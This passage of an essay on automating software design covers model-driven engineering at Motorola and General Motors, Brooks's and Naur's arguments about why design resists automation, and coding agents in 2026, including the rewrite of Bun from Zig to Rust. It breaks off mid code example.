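The code correctly blocks approval of a draft, but it lets managers approve their own timesheets because the model has no rule against it. The last row of the table leaves out even more. To move a timesheet to "Paid", the program has to calculate the pay, which means deciding which week the Sunday night shift belongs to. It also has to handle the case where the bank's computer stops responding just after the company sends the money. If the program leaves the timesheet as "Approved" and tries again, it may pay the employee twice. If it changes the state to "Paid", the employee may get nothing. The developers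 could add a state called "Payment uncertain" and have a clerk call the bank, but they would have to anticipate the problem first.

Real generators have the same gap. In *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) used a generator that fills in Java templates from a model. The generated programs reproduced the model's classes, the links between them and their states, but contained none of the business logic.

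Developers can supply the missing parts in the model itself, using what OMG calls an action language, but then they are programming again. If they instead write ordinary Java alongside the generated code, they run into the same trouble that CASE users had with repositories and hand edits. *Evidences of the mismatch between industry and academy on modelling language quality* (Giraldo, España and Pastor, 2016) collects complaints about MDE from industry, several of which concern models and code no longer matching. In one survey it quotes, 40% of respondents called integrating generated code a significant problem, but 36% did not.

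OMG's guide was fairly modest about automation. It allowed people to do the transformation by hand, and noted that the extra information needed would often come from the designer's practical knowledge. It said fully automatic generation was possible where a company builds many similar systems, has made the architectural decisions once for all of them, and has stored those decisions in its templates and generators. The guide even called generating software from models "truly just another level of compilation", which is close to what Parnas had said about automatic programming.

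### Motorola

Motorola had started using model-driven engineering long before OMG's vote. *Model-Driven Engineering in a Large Industrial Context* (Baker, Loh and Weil, 2005) reviews more than 15 years of its use at the company. Engineers built rigorous models throughout development, particularly for telecommunications systems that had to be highly reliable, and Motorola shipped millions of lines of code based on those models.

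*Where is the Proof?*, Mohagheghi and Dehlen's review of MDE in industry, reports figures from two papers by Motorola engineers. Generators could produce 65% to 96% of the code, depending on its type. They were unlikely to produce low-level code because the design models did not describe it.

Motorola's engineers reported that productivity rose by a factor of two to eight. They measured it in "equivalent" lines of source code, so the result depends on how many handwritten lines they counted a model as replacing. Motorola also had no common baseline, so the factors are rough estimates, and they come from people describing their own company's methods. They are plausible, though. If every line took equal effort and the models took none, generating 65% of the code would make coding 2.9 times as fast, and generating 96% would make it 25 times as fast. Models do take work, so actual gains should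 be lower.

Motorola's results on defects are more relevant to the automation of design. An earlier study at the company had found 1.2 to 4 times fewer defects overall. Engineers could run a model as a simulation before any code existed, and this caught about 30% more defects than the most rigorous inspections. Correctly repairing a mistake often took 30 to 70 times less time when they found and fixed it in the model. The simulation helped people notice design mistakes while changes were still easy, much as the Requirements Apprentice did with its library, but Motorola used it on products it sold.

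Motorola automated 90% of its tests, but test cycle time fell by only 30%, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The remaining tests and related work, such as tracing the cause of a failure, presumably took up most of the cycle.

Many teams at Motorola still had serious trouble adopting the approach. They lacked a well-defined process and the necessary skills, and found it hard to change how they worked. Tools from outside vendors worked poorly on large systems. According to a later paper, *Experiences in Deploying Model-driven Engineering* (Weigert, Weil and colleagues, 2007), the most important things were a suitable modeling language, a powerful code generator made for the domain, and a team to support the engineers.

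### Small trials elsewhere

Few other companies published numbers. Mohagheghi and Dehlen searched for industrial studies from 2000 to June 2007 and found 25 papers that described an actual application. Twenty described single projects, and only two of those, both from Motorola, had any quantitative data. Only seven papers covered completed projects.

The direct comparisons of productivity were small and gave conflicting results:

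| Organization | What it compared | Result with MDE |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware Company | Two teams building the same application | 330 hours instead of 507.5 |
| WM-Data | Two developers against the company's earlier data | 24% gain |
| WesternGeco | Two tasks with MDE and two without | No difference |
| Enabler | Two developers building one module twice | 27% loss |
| France Telecom | Five units of software against earlier data | 20% gain in design, 69% in coding |

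Most of these results have an obvious weakness. The software vendor Compuware commissioned the first, in which the MDE team had a tool with ready-made transformations. Only eight of the 24 developers who started the WesternGeco experiment finished it, because of problems with the tools and the difficulty of the tasks. Enabler attributed much of its loss to immature tools and estimated that the loss would otherwise have been 10%. France Telecom did not count the work of building its tools, which took about one person-year, plus 0.4 person-years to maintain.

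France Telecom's is the most useful of the five for a forecaster because it separates design from coding. If testing took as long as before, those improvements would make a project on Brooks's schedule only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast, whether "gain" means more output per hour or fewer hours.

Mohagheghi and Dehlen concluded that the evidence was too limited to generalize from. They also warned that companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures.

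### Home-made languages

In a later, larger study, *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering*, Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield surveyed 450 people who worked with MDE and interviewed 22 more at 17 companies in nine industries. Reported productivity changes ranged from a 27% loss to an 800% gain, but most companies seemed to gain 20% to 30%. The cost of training and reorganization could easily cancel out a gain of that size. Whittle and colleagues also concluded that MDE was widespread. That is harder to accept, because a survey of people who work with a method can't measure how many others don't use it.

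The companies that succeeded had mostly created their own modeling languages or used ones made for their field. General-purpose languages such as UML, OMG's standard notation for software diagrams, needed a lot of customization first. Developers would notice that they kept writing similar code, invent a small language for just that part of the system, and write a generator for it, in as little as two weeks. One project might use several such languages. Mohagheghi and Dehlen had likewise found that tools built in-house were key to several successes.

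This way of working reverses the order OMG had in mind. The developers had already solved the same problem several times by hand, so they understood the code before they wrote the generator. The generator let them reuse a design they had done themselves, as the repository did at First Boston.

Model-driven engineering went badly when companies bought a tool and ordered developers to use it. At one company, developers couldn't fit a commercial tool they were required to use to their process, so they altered the tool, edited the generated code and bypassed both when they had to. *Model-Driven Engineering Practices in Industry* (Hutchinson, Rouncefield and Whittle, 2011), a close study of three companies, also stressed organizational and social factors over technical ones.

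When asked about the benefits of MDE, the interviewees talked more about architecture than about generated code. They all said that MDE made it easier to define an architecture explicitly. At one company, developers used small languages to generate large parts of a complex system. They gradually learned to separate the simple parts, which they could generate, from the complex parts, which experienced programmers had to write, and they came to understand the architecture much better in the process. The developers made this division themselves, but they might never have worked it out without a generator.

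Whittle and colleagues found that companies working in one domain, such as cars, printers or financial applications, were more likely to use MDE than companies that wrote software of every kind. A large software consultancy had used MDE successfully with clients in particular domains but thought it unlikely to succeed in-house.

### Cruise control

Control software shows why the domain matters so much. Carmakers use a program called Simulink, in which an engineer draws a controller as a diagram of blocks joined by lines. For cruise control, one block subtracts the car's speed from the speed the driver has set. Another adds up this error over time, and two more multiply the error and its running total by fixed numbers. The sum sets the throttle, as a percentage of fully open. A generator can turn the blocks into a few lines of code that the car's computer runs 100 times a second:

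```
error = target - speed;
total = total + error * 0.01;
throttle = 5 * error + total;
```

The diagram contains the whole calculation, unlike the table of timesheet states, which leaves out the pay rules. The engineer may still have to adjust it to suit the car's computer, for example by choosing how precisely to store each number, but does not have to add missing rules by hand.

The engineer can also test the diagram before generating any code, by connecting it to a second set of blocks that calculates how a car of a given weight responds to the throttle, the wind and the slope of the road. Suppose a steep hill holds the car at 90 km/h for 30 seconds when the driver has set 100. The error is 10, so the total grows by 300. At the top of the hill, the controller calculates a throttle setting of more than 300%. The real throttle therefore stays fully open for several seconds after the car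 has passed 100 km/h. After seeing this in the simulation, the engineer can stop the total from growing whenever the throttle is fully open.

A generator would have translated the faulty diagram as accurately as the corrected one. The engineer found the fault by thinking to simulate a steep hill. The simulation could then show what the car would do because the laws of motion are known and don't change from year to year. The payroll team has no equations that predict how a depot's staff will react to their pay slips.

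Control engineers also already had a notation: they had drawn controllers as block diagrams for decades before MathWorks, the maker of Simulink, made those diagrams executable. Whittle and colleagues similarly observed that companies' own specialists often already sketch models informally. One interviewee said it was easier to make such sketches precise than to start modeling from nothing.

Finally, a control system needs a written specification whether or not a tool will generate code from it. Engineers need the equations to show that the car or aircraft will be stable, and makers of safety-critical systems have to document the required behavior in detail for regulators, so a model adds little work. A payroll team that could have settled many details while coding has to build a complete model on top of its usual work. These advantages resemble the conditions under which Brooks had seen program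 generators succeed.

Aircraft makers such as Airbus use SCADE to generate code for flight controls and other safety-critical systems. Aviation authorities accept evidence that its generator translates models correctly, so developers can skip much of the work of checking the generated code against the model. Whittle and colleagues came across the opposite result with government information systems. Code from off-the-shelf generators was so inefficient and hard to read that the cost of certifying it rose eightfold. NASA's *Guidebook on Model-Based Software Engineering and Auto-Generated Code* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Schumann and colleagues, 2018) covers the subject.

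### What changed at General Motors

Selim, Wang and colleagues noted in *Model Transformations for Migrating Legacy Models* (2012) that many carmakers had adopted models for their control software. General Motors had its own modeling language, and the researchers worked on converting the company's older models to a newer industry standard. Models can thus become outdated too, although OMG had hoped they would outlast the technology around them.

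Jorge Aranda, a software researcher, interviewed people in several roles at General Motors during its move to the modeling tools Simulink and Rhapsody. Previously, one engineer would work out the physics and a software engineer would implement it. With the new tools, some control engineers could specify the behavior they wanted directly in a model. They now did most of the technical work, while software engineers tested models, dealt with review boards and checked that everyone followed company standards. Many resented this, and morale was still poor months after the change.

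The tools came close to delivering software without programmers for these control engineers, who knew what the car should do and wrote the program themselves, as payroll clerks do with spreadsheets. But the company still needed software engineers for the process around the code and for technical problems that the tools couldn't handle. Aranda judged that any productivity gains were incremental. People still had to settle conflicts between the groups involved and turn a real-world problem into something a computer could represent. *An Exploratory Study of Forces and Frictions Affecting Large-Scale Model-Driven Development* (2012), based on 20 interviews at a large automotive company, likewise found that organizational pressures mattered more than the difficulty of thinking in models.

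Aranda's readers disputed how far these findings apply elsewhere. One replied that Simulink and Rhapsody resembled the CASE tools of the 1980s because the vendor had fixed the modeling language. He claimed that languages made for a company's own problems commonly raise productivity five to ten times. But he sold a tool for building such languages, and most companies in the survey by Whittle and colleagues gained far less even though many had them.

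### Can AI make the models?

Calamo and colleagues put the peak of MDE's popularity in the early 2010s. They attributed part of the later decline to programmers moving toward languages such as JavaScript and Python. In their opinion, which they did not back with measurements, the main reason was that turning a client's requirements into a good model is very hard and fewer and fewer professionals can do it. That explanation fits the survey's typical gain of 20% to 30%, which was too small to make up for much difficult extra work. Cabot added that models have become more complicated because they now have to cover features such as voice interfaces and AI components.

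AI systems that write code from an English description have removed another reason to use MDE, which was to get a prototype quickly. But they might also make formal models easier to create. Cabot proposed "vibe modeling", in which a person describes a system to an AI system and they work out a formal model in conversation. An ordinary generator, which always gives the same output for the same input, then writes the code. Cabot argued that people who can't program could check the model more easily than the code, and that they wouldn't have to recheck the code each time they regenerated it.

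The timesheet example supports part of this argument. A payroll clerk could read the four-row table and might well object that managers sometimes need to correct an approved timesheet. It is harder to notice that the table lacks a state for uncertain payments, for the same reason that people miss omissions in spreadsheets. An AI system could help by asking what should happen if the bank doesn't respond, but Cabot listed choosing such questions among the unsolved problems. Early studies he reviewed found AI systems weak at identifying relationships between classes, but some of these studies tested systems as old as GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

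Calamo and colleagues tested a different use of models, as instructions for coding agents. They took eight business cases that came with written descriptions and human-made models, and generated a Java program from each model. Agents then had to build a modern web application for each case. The researchers used tests derived from the models to check whether the new programs had the right classes, links and states.

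| Main AI model | Input besides the description | Tests passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Generated Java code | 99.5% | $119 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Generated Java code | 66% | $62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Formal model | 96% | $37 |

With the cheaper AI model, replacing the Java code with the formal model raised the pass rate by 30 percentage points and cut the cost by 40%. Calamo and colleagues suggested that the code contained the same information, but that the weaker AI model failed to pick it out from everything else. The stronger AI model passed nearly every test without the formal model, so the benefit of providing one may shrink as AI systems improve.

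The comparison also favored the formal models because they explicitly listed the states and events that the tests would check. The researchers didn't try giving the agents the description alone, which would have shown how much a formal model adds to a clear description in English. The descriptions were also clearer than most payroll departments could supply. Teachers had used the cases for more than ten years, with over 100 students a year, and had refined the wording until it pointed unambiguously to the intended model.

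## Why design resisted: Brooks, Naur and their critics

In all five cases, tools took over much of the coding and left people with most of the design. The computer scientists Frederick Brooks and Peter Naur had offered explanations by 1986. Brooks thought the difficulty lay in the nature of software, while Naur thought programs depend on an understanding that programmers can't fully write down. If either found a permanent limit, AI systems should run into it too, but if they were describing weaknesses in the tools of their day, more capable systems may overcome those weaknesses.

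### Four essential difficulties

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks argued that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing a set of interlocking concepts. He thought expressing those concepts in a programming language was easier, and he called syntax errors "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems. He gave four reasons why the conceptual work would always be hard: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility.

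Software is complex because its parts are all different. A tall building has hundreds of identical windows, but a programmer who notices two similar pieces of code merges them into one. A payroll system that covers more kinds of employee therefore needs more rules, and each new rule may interact with the old ones. Physicists can leave details out of a model and still make good predictions, but payroll software built from a model that leaves out a cold-weather allowance will underpay the employees entitled to it.

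Brooks used "conformity" to mean that software has to fit arrangements other people made. Physicists can hope to find simple laws underneath a messy phenomenon, but a team writing payroll software has to match tax codes, union agreements and bank file formats that different people wrote at different times. Redesigning the software won't make these simpler.

People also keep changing successful software. Users think of new things to do with it, laws change, and the program outlives the computer it first ran on. People alter buildings too, but the cost discourages them.

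Finally, software is invisible. A floor plan shows that a room has no door. A program has no shape in space, so describing it takes several diagrams, which might show which parts use which, where the data go, and what happens in what order. Brooks doubted that overlaying them would give anyone a good overview. He was too pessimistic about some fields, since a single block diagram of a cruise control contains the whole calculation.

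The four properties have different implications for automation. Complexity and invisibility are largely burdens on human memory and attention. Brooks blamed complexity for poor communication within teams and for the damage done when experienced people leave. Both properties might be much less of a problem for a machine that could keep the whole program in view. Conformity and changeability come from outside the program, so a more capable programmer can't remove them. For example, tax software has to change when the tax law does.

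### The forecast

Brooks then argued that the three advances that had helped programmers most all removed accidental difficulties, and that each had a natural limit. High-level languages such as Fortran had raised productivity at least fivefold, by most observers' estimates. Programming environments such as Unix made it easy to use several tools together. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, gave programmers their results while they still remembered what they were doing. But people don't notice delays shorter than about a tenth of a second, so making the computer respond faster than that doesn't help.

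Brooks judged the new proposals of 1986 by the same standard. He thought program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, would be valuable for some systems. But someone still had to get the specification right, and he thought much of the work of programming was debugging the specification. He concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He did expect a tenfold gain from steady work on many improvements together.

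Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding exactly what to build, because "the client does not know what he wants". Suppose a finance director asks for a payroll program that works just like the old manual system. Under that system, a clerk who saw a 90-hour week on a timesheet would telephone the depot. The program could hold back the payment, pay the full amount and send a warning, or pay for 40 hours until someone confirms the rest. The director has never had to choose between these options, and may choose differently after seeing how often the warnings appear. Brooks believed no client could completely specify a modern program before trying some versions of it.

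Brooks therefore recommended building prototypes early and adding to a working program step by step. He also advised people to buy software when they could, since *n* customers for one program multiply its developers' productivity by *n*. Brad Cox, who based a company on his disagreement with the essay, wrote in a preface to a copy of it that Brooks had not even mentioned markets as a solution. This was unfair, because Brooks had called the mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering and had proposed a marketplace for individual modules. Both men saw that sharing software through a market could spare people from solving the same essential problem again.

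### Why Brooks dismissed AI

Many people in 1986 expected artificial intelligence to bring the tenfold gain. Brooks replied using two definitions of AI that he took from Parnas.

Under the broader definition, AI means getting computers to solve problems that used to require human intelligence. Brooks agreed with Parnas that this work was a collection of unrelated techniques. Methods for recognizing speech had little in common with methods for recognizing images, so he saw no reason why progress in either should help programmers. He thought even perfect speech recognition would only make programs easier to enter, and the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

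The narrower definition covered expert systems, which apply rules collected from human experts. Brooks was more hopeful about these because he thought they might suggest tests or likely causes of a fault, letting beginners draw on the experience of the best programmers. But someone would first have to find experts who could explain why they did things, and then turn their explanations into rules.

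Two parts of this reasoning have not held up. Neural networks now recognize both speech and images, and related networks write programs. Those networks learn from large amounts of text and code, so nobody has to interview an expert and write down the rules. Brooks's point about deciding what to say is still a good argument against tools that only help people express their decisions, but it doesn't apply to a system that can help make them.

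### Luu's objection

Brooks's case against a tenfold gain relied on Amdahl's law, so it needed an estimate of the share of all effort spent on accidental difficulty. The engineer Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, objected that nobody can know this share in advance, because people don't attempt tasks with too much accidental difficulty.

One of Luu's examples was a routine question about how much computing power a company's software used. In 2020, Luu could answer such questions within minutes, using queries that took a year's worth of processor time. By Luu's rough calculation, doing a year of a 1986 desktop processor's work in five minutes would have taken about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and Cray reportedly made only 27 of them. No programmer in 1986 spent time on such a query, so a survey of how programmers spent their time would have missed the difficulty.

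Luu also argued that Brooks had dismissed kinds of tools that were about to improve greatly. Microsoft's Windows 2000 project had 1,400 developers, but its version control software, which tracks changes to the code, did not support separate branches, so developers had to copy the entire code and merge the copies by hand. The team could merge 100 changes on a good day and none on a bad day. Luu estimated that better tools for version control and testing, along with faster computers, could have made this at least ten times faster. Brooks had also expected little further gain from new languages, just before languages that manage memory automatically took over most programming.

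In Luu's own work, essential difficulty seemed to make up less than 1% of the total, which would put the ceiling on productivity gains above a factor of 100. That estimate probably doesn't apply to most large projects, because Luu was both client and programmer, like the clerk with the overtime spreadsheet, and could change a query after seeing the chart. New Jersey's motor vehicle system, by contrast, had to satisfy clerks, police, courts and a legislature that changed the requirements halfway through.

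The main objection still holds, though. The accidental share depends on the mix of work, and the mix changes as tools improve. Gustafson had found the same problem with Amdahl's formula, because scientists used bigger machines to run bigger simulations.

### A ten-year forecast and a permanent limit

Brooks made a ten-year forecast and a broader claim that software "will always be hard". Luu complained that Brooks defended the forecast when challenged and then restated the broader claim.

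Brooks's ten-year forecast covered single developments from 1986 to 1996. None of the tools in the earlier sections clearly proves it wrong. The tenfold gain that Banker and Kauffman reported at First Boston comes closest, but the bank's own managers estimated a much smaller gain. A strict test is impossible because, as Luu pointed out, Brooks never defined what counts as a single development. The forecast expired 30 years ago, and Brooks reached it by going through the tools he knew about, so it implies nothing about a tool invented later.

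The broader claim would matter more for AI. In 1995, in a passage that Luu quotes, Brooks estimated that accidental work had fallen to about half of the total or less. If so, all future tools for expressing programs, combined, could at most double productivity. Brooks called this his opinion and said that measurement could in principle settle it.

But even if Brooks was right about the share, the ceiling applies only if tools don't speed up the essential work. "Essential" describes where a difficulty comes from, and a machine may still be able to handle it. For the Sunday night shift, a machine could find the company's existing rule or propose a new one. If it did this faster than people, the essential part of the job would take less time too.

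Brooks's own essay gives a reason to think essential work can go much faster. He reported that the best designers produce simpler and faster programs with less effort, and that the gap between great and average designers approaches a factor of ten. A machine that designed as well as the best people would tackle the essential difficulty directly, which Brooks thought was the only way to get large gains.

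Some recent writers have applied Brooks's argument to AI. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that AI tools reduce the work of implementation but leave requirements, architecture and validation largely to people. The programmer Wes McKinney reached a similar view after months of working with coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and correct code over many steps. He found that accidental complexity was no longer a problem in itself, but that agents could not reliably tell it from essential complexity and added much unnecessary code.

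McKinney doubted that even a flawless coding agent would make it easier to work out what to build. He is right about an agent that only codes. He also admitted that the problems he described might look "charmingly quaint in two years", so his experience is better evidence about the agents he used than about a permanent limit.

### Naur's two compiler teams

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how their program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People with a theory can do something well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

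In Naur's main example, one team had written a good compiler for a programming language. A second team wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer, and decided to build on the first team's work. The first team gave the second its complete code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice.

The second team showed the first its plans for adding the extensions. In several important cases, the second team had not used features of the compiler that would have handled the extension neatly, although these were described at length in the documents. Instead, it had proposed patches that would have destroyed much of the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of the first team saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

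Someone could make the same mistake with the payroll system. Its designers keep allowances in a table, so adding one takes only a new entry. A programmer who doesn't see the point of the table might add an allowance for night work directly to the pay calculation. Everyone is paid correctly that month, but the next person who changes the allowances has to look in two places.

With the first team's help, the second team produced a good compiler. Other programmers later took it over without that help. About ten years later, a member of the first team learned that the original structure was still visible but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

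Naur listed three things that programmers with a theory of their program can do and that documents can't fully convey. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how a requested change resembles what the program already does. New programmers acquire these abilities by working closely with people who already have them. Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if the program still ran. He thought reviving the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and recommended writing a new program instead.

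His reason was that no set of written rules can capture the resemblances a programmer has to notice, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. He added, drawing on Ryle, that people can follow rules well or badly. If following a rule well required another rule, following that one well would require a third, and so on forever.

Naur's evidence was a handful of cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, with no measurements. The compiler story also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. The documents described the features that the second team neglected, so the team had the information but didn't recognize when to use it, which a better reader might have done.

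The comparison with faces is also no longer convincing. Computers now learn to recognize faces from examples, even though nobody has written down the criteria. Naur may have been right that rules are not enough, but systems that learn this way don't depend on written rules.

### A reader that can ask questions

An AI system can read all of a program's code and documents, and it can question the program's authors if they are still available. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes two opposing views on whether this is enough to give the system a theory of the program. In Naur's view, a model can't learn the theory, so the programmer has to hold it. In the other view, which goes back to Donald Knuth's idea of writing programs as explanations for people, good prose conveys a theory very well.

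*Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects Naur's view outright. It argues that coding agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory has to exist outside anyone's head, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and run it. This is a good reason to write down more of the theory, but it doesn't show that all of it can be written down. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics takes a middle position, arguing that a program carries traces of its theory and that language models are "inhumanly good" at following them. But the models still extend programs in strange ways, according to codepoetics, because they lack the theory itself.

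Models form some internal picture of a program. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity could recover properties of the program it was editing and of versions it had not written yet. This is part of what Naur meant by a programmer's theory of a program, but that theory also covers how the code relates to the world, and the tests concerned only the code.

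In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to Naur's idea of reviving a program from its documents. AI models wrote design documents for 29 Python libraries, using an outline of each library's parts and files such as its introduction for users. A coding agent then rebuilt each library from scratch, using the design documents, a description of the interface and some of the tests.

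The agent rebuilt the libraries once from a statement of their purpose alone, and again with the recovered requirements and architecture added. The rebuilt libraries passed about a third of the hidden tests either way (33.7% and 35.8%, a difference that was not significant). But the fuller documents made the structure more like the original, raising a score for how well the modules matched from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 1.

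The documents conveyed some of the architecture but didn't make the programs work better. This supports Naur only weakly, because the documents came from an outline of the code, which would have left out much of the detailed behavior. A fuller test of his claim would give the agent everything the original authors wrote and ask it to extend the program without damaging its structure.

It helps to ask a program's original developers about what they never wrote down. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer complained that a person could ask colleagues why code was written a certain way, but that "the model has no way to ask". Some teams solved this by having their agents pause when they lacked knowledge, so that a developer could find the person who had it. The obstacle in these cases was how the teams had connected the agents to people.

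Authors can't always answer, because they may have left, forgotten, or never put their reasons into words. An agent can then learn by trying things. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a system that gathers tacit knowledge from development work, attaches it to the relevant parts of the code, and supplies it whenever an agent works on those parts. Naur similarly recommended that human newcomers learn by working on the program under supervision.

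The strict version of Naur's argument would not apply to a system with all these abilities, since it would not be working from documents alone. But the system would still depend on someone having had a theory in the first place. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* also found teams deploying agent-written code before anyone understood it well. By Naur's definition, such a program may never have been alive. Some of these teams, though, cared more about being able to regenerate the code than about preserving it. This is close to Naur's advice to rewrite dead programs, which is much easier to follow when rewriting takes little effort.

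### The five cases compared

Brooks and Naur both described real obstacles, but neither account explains every case. Some tools had serious management or training problems that had little to do with the nature of software.

| Tool | What it automated | What stayed with people | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic programming | Translation into machine code, and whole programs in narrow fields such as sorting | Requirements and, in most fields, the method of solution | Short requests left much undecided, and the systems lacked expert knowledge of users' fields |
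| Fourth-generation languages | The steps for producing reports, screens and queries | Designing databases, choosing reports, speeding up heavily used programs | Requests left out how many people would use a program and how long they could wait |
| CASE tools | Drawing designs, checking them for consistency, generating some code | Finding out what users needed | The tools had only the information that analysts entered, and many staff never used them |
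| Spreadsheets and low-code tools | Recalculation, standard forms and screens | Choosing the right formulas, finding errors, maintaining shared files | A wrong formula could be a valid calculation, and users rarely tested |
| Model-driven engineering | Code from complete models | Making the models and thinking of unusual cases | Models lacked rules that nobody had thought of, and many teams lacked the skills |

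Automation went furthest in two kinds of cases. In the first, which included sorting and cruise control, experts had already worked out how to describe and solve the problem. In the second, the person who understood the problem also wrote the program, as scientists did in Fortran, clerks did in spreadsheets and control engineers did at General Motors.

### Three causes and a Sunday night shift

The reasons in the table reflect three causes. Sometimes the information a design needed did not yet exist anywhere. Sometimes it existed, but the tool lacked the knowledge to find or use it. Sometimes the tool could do the work, but the organization could not absorb it.

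All three can affect the same line of the payroll program. Suppose the program has to assign a Sunday night shift to a week. If the clerks have always counted it toward the week it ends in, the information exists and the tool only has to find it. A CASE checker couldn't, because it had no way to question the clerks.

Now suppose the company is adding its first Sunday night shift. The finance director wants to count it toward the week it starts in, which would save on overtime, and the union wants to count it toward the week it ends in. No expert can look up the answer, because there won't be one until the two sides agree.

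Or suppose the new program has the right rule, but one depot keeps using its old spreadsheet because nobody has trained the staff. People still get the wrong pay, even though the design is finished and correct.

*A field study of the software design process for large systems*, based on interviews with people from 17 large projects in the 1980s, found problems of all three kinds. Few people on the projects knew much of what was already known about the field the software was for. Requirements conflicted and kept changing, which often meant that someone still had to make a decision. Communication broke down, which was partly an organizational problem but also kept existing knowledge from the people who needed it.

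### What each cause predicts

A tool that lacks knowledge should improve as AI systems learn more. Rich and Waters had ruled out a general-purpose automatic programmer for end users because it would lack the necessary knowledge. If most of design's resistance to automation came from missing knowledge, a system that knew every field and could interview the staff would take over most of design. Limits that held for decades might then disappear within a few years, and the long record of failure would have contained no sign of the change.

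More intelligence helps less when the necessary information doesn't exist yet. A capable system could notice the missing decision early, show the director and the union what each rule would cost, and build both versions for them to try, but it would still have to wait for them to agree. Other information has to come from experiments, such as whether a version of sparse attention works in a very large model. Progress then depends on how fast people decide or how fast the experiment runs.

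People can reduce the waiting by letting the system choose. A director who doesn't care which week the shift belongs to can accept the system's suggestion, just as small firms accepted the rules in standard payroll packages. The decision then takes no time, and the remaining limit is how much the owners will delegate.

If the organization is the obstacle, a more capable tool may arrive years before it has much effect. The Pentagon's CASE program failed this way, and so did many purchases by private companies. Organizational obstacles delay gains without limiting how large they can eventually be. The delay may be shorter if a tool needs less training than CASE did, or if new companies organize their work around it. But a tool that makes more changes possible also gives managers and reviewers more to approve.

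The difference between the causes can matter more than the difference between coding and design. In the twelve-month payroll project, a tool that only made coding instantaneous would cut the time to ten months. If two of the twelve months went to decisions that nobody had made yet, and the rest depended on existing knowledge, a system that did the rest instantly would finish in two months, six times as fast. If those decisions took only a week, it would finish about 52 times as fast. None of the studies of the five tools measured how long teams spent learning existing rules and how long they spent waiting for someone to make new ones.

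## Coding agents in 2025 and 2026: which old limits have fallen

Coding agents can look for the information they need, whereas earlier tools could use only what someone had entered in the right form. Agents read existing code and documents, draw on broad knowledge of fields such as accounting, and test their own work. In 2026 engineers used them to rewrite programs of more than half a million lines in days or months. But the best-documented successes began with an existing program or a clear brief, so they are weak evidence of how well agents make design decisions that nobody has made yet.

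### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. Suppose a payroll clerk writes, "Add a cold-weather allowance for the northern depot." An agent might go through these steps:

1. Search the code for other allowances and find the table that holds them.
2. Read the company's notes on pay and find that the allowance applies from November to March.
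3. Add an entry to the table, and write a test for someone who moves to the depot in mid-January.
4. Run all the tests. One fails because the pay slip has room for only six allowances.
5. Make room on the pay slip, run the tests again, and tell the clerk that it assumed the January employee gets half the allowance.

A 4GL request could not have uncovered the pay slip problem, and a CASE tool would have needed an analyst to define the allowance. KBEmacs could fill in some missing details, but only if the programmer knew which cliché to ask for. The agent's last step, filling gaps with reasonable assumptions and reporting them, is what Rich and Waters wanted from an automatic programmer.

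Rich and Waters had ruled out a fully automatic system that could serve end users in every field, because no system contained enough knowledge. That limit has largely gone for small programs. In early 2025, *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, by the programmer Dave Thomas, already described non-programmers creating simple programs with Claude and ChatGPT.

Running tests lets an agent correct many of its mistakes, but only those that a test reveals. If a company's notes give an old start date for an allowance that now starts in October, an agent relying on those notes will make the same error in its code and its new test.

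### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a widely used program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because some code released memory twice, too early or never. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once. He also decided then that the new code would follow the old code closely, with the same architecture, so that his team could still maintain it.

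Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents began translating all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at a time. None of the code ran at first. The agents fixed the compiler errors, got Bun's commands working one by one, and then went through the failing tests.

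Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig. On one version of Linux, it contained 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

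Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which makes the agents about 33 times as fast. That estimate is his own guess, and he says the team would never have attempted the project by hand. He also works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The 11 days ended before anyone relied on the new code. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to it in June, about six weeks after the work began. If the work is timed until that switch, the agents were about eight times as fast.

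The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. A simplified version of one is:

```
assert(addFile(name));          // Zig
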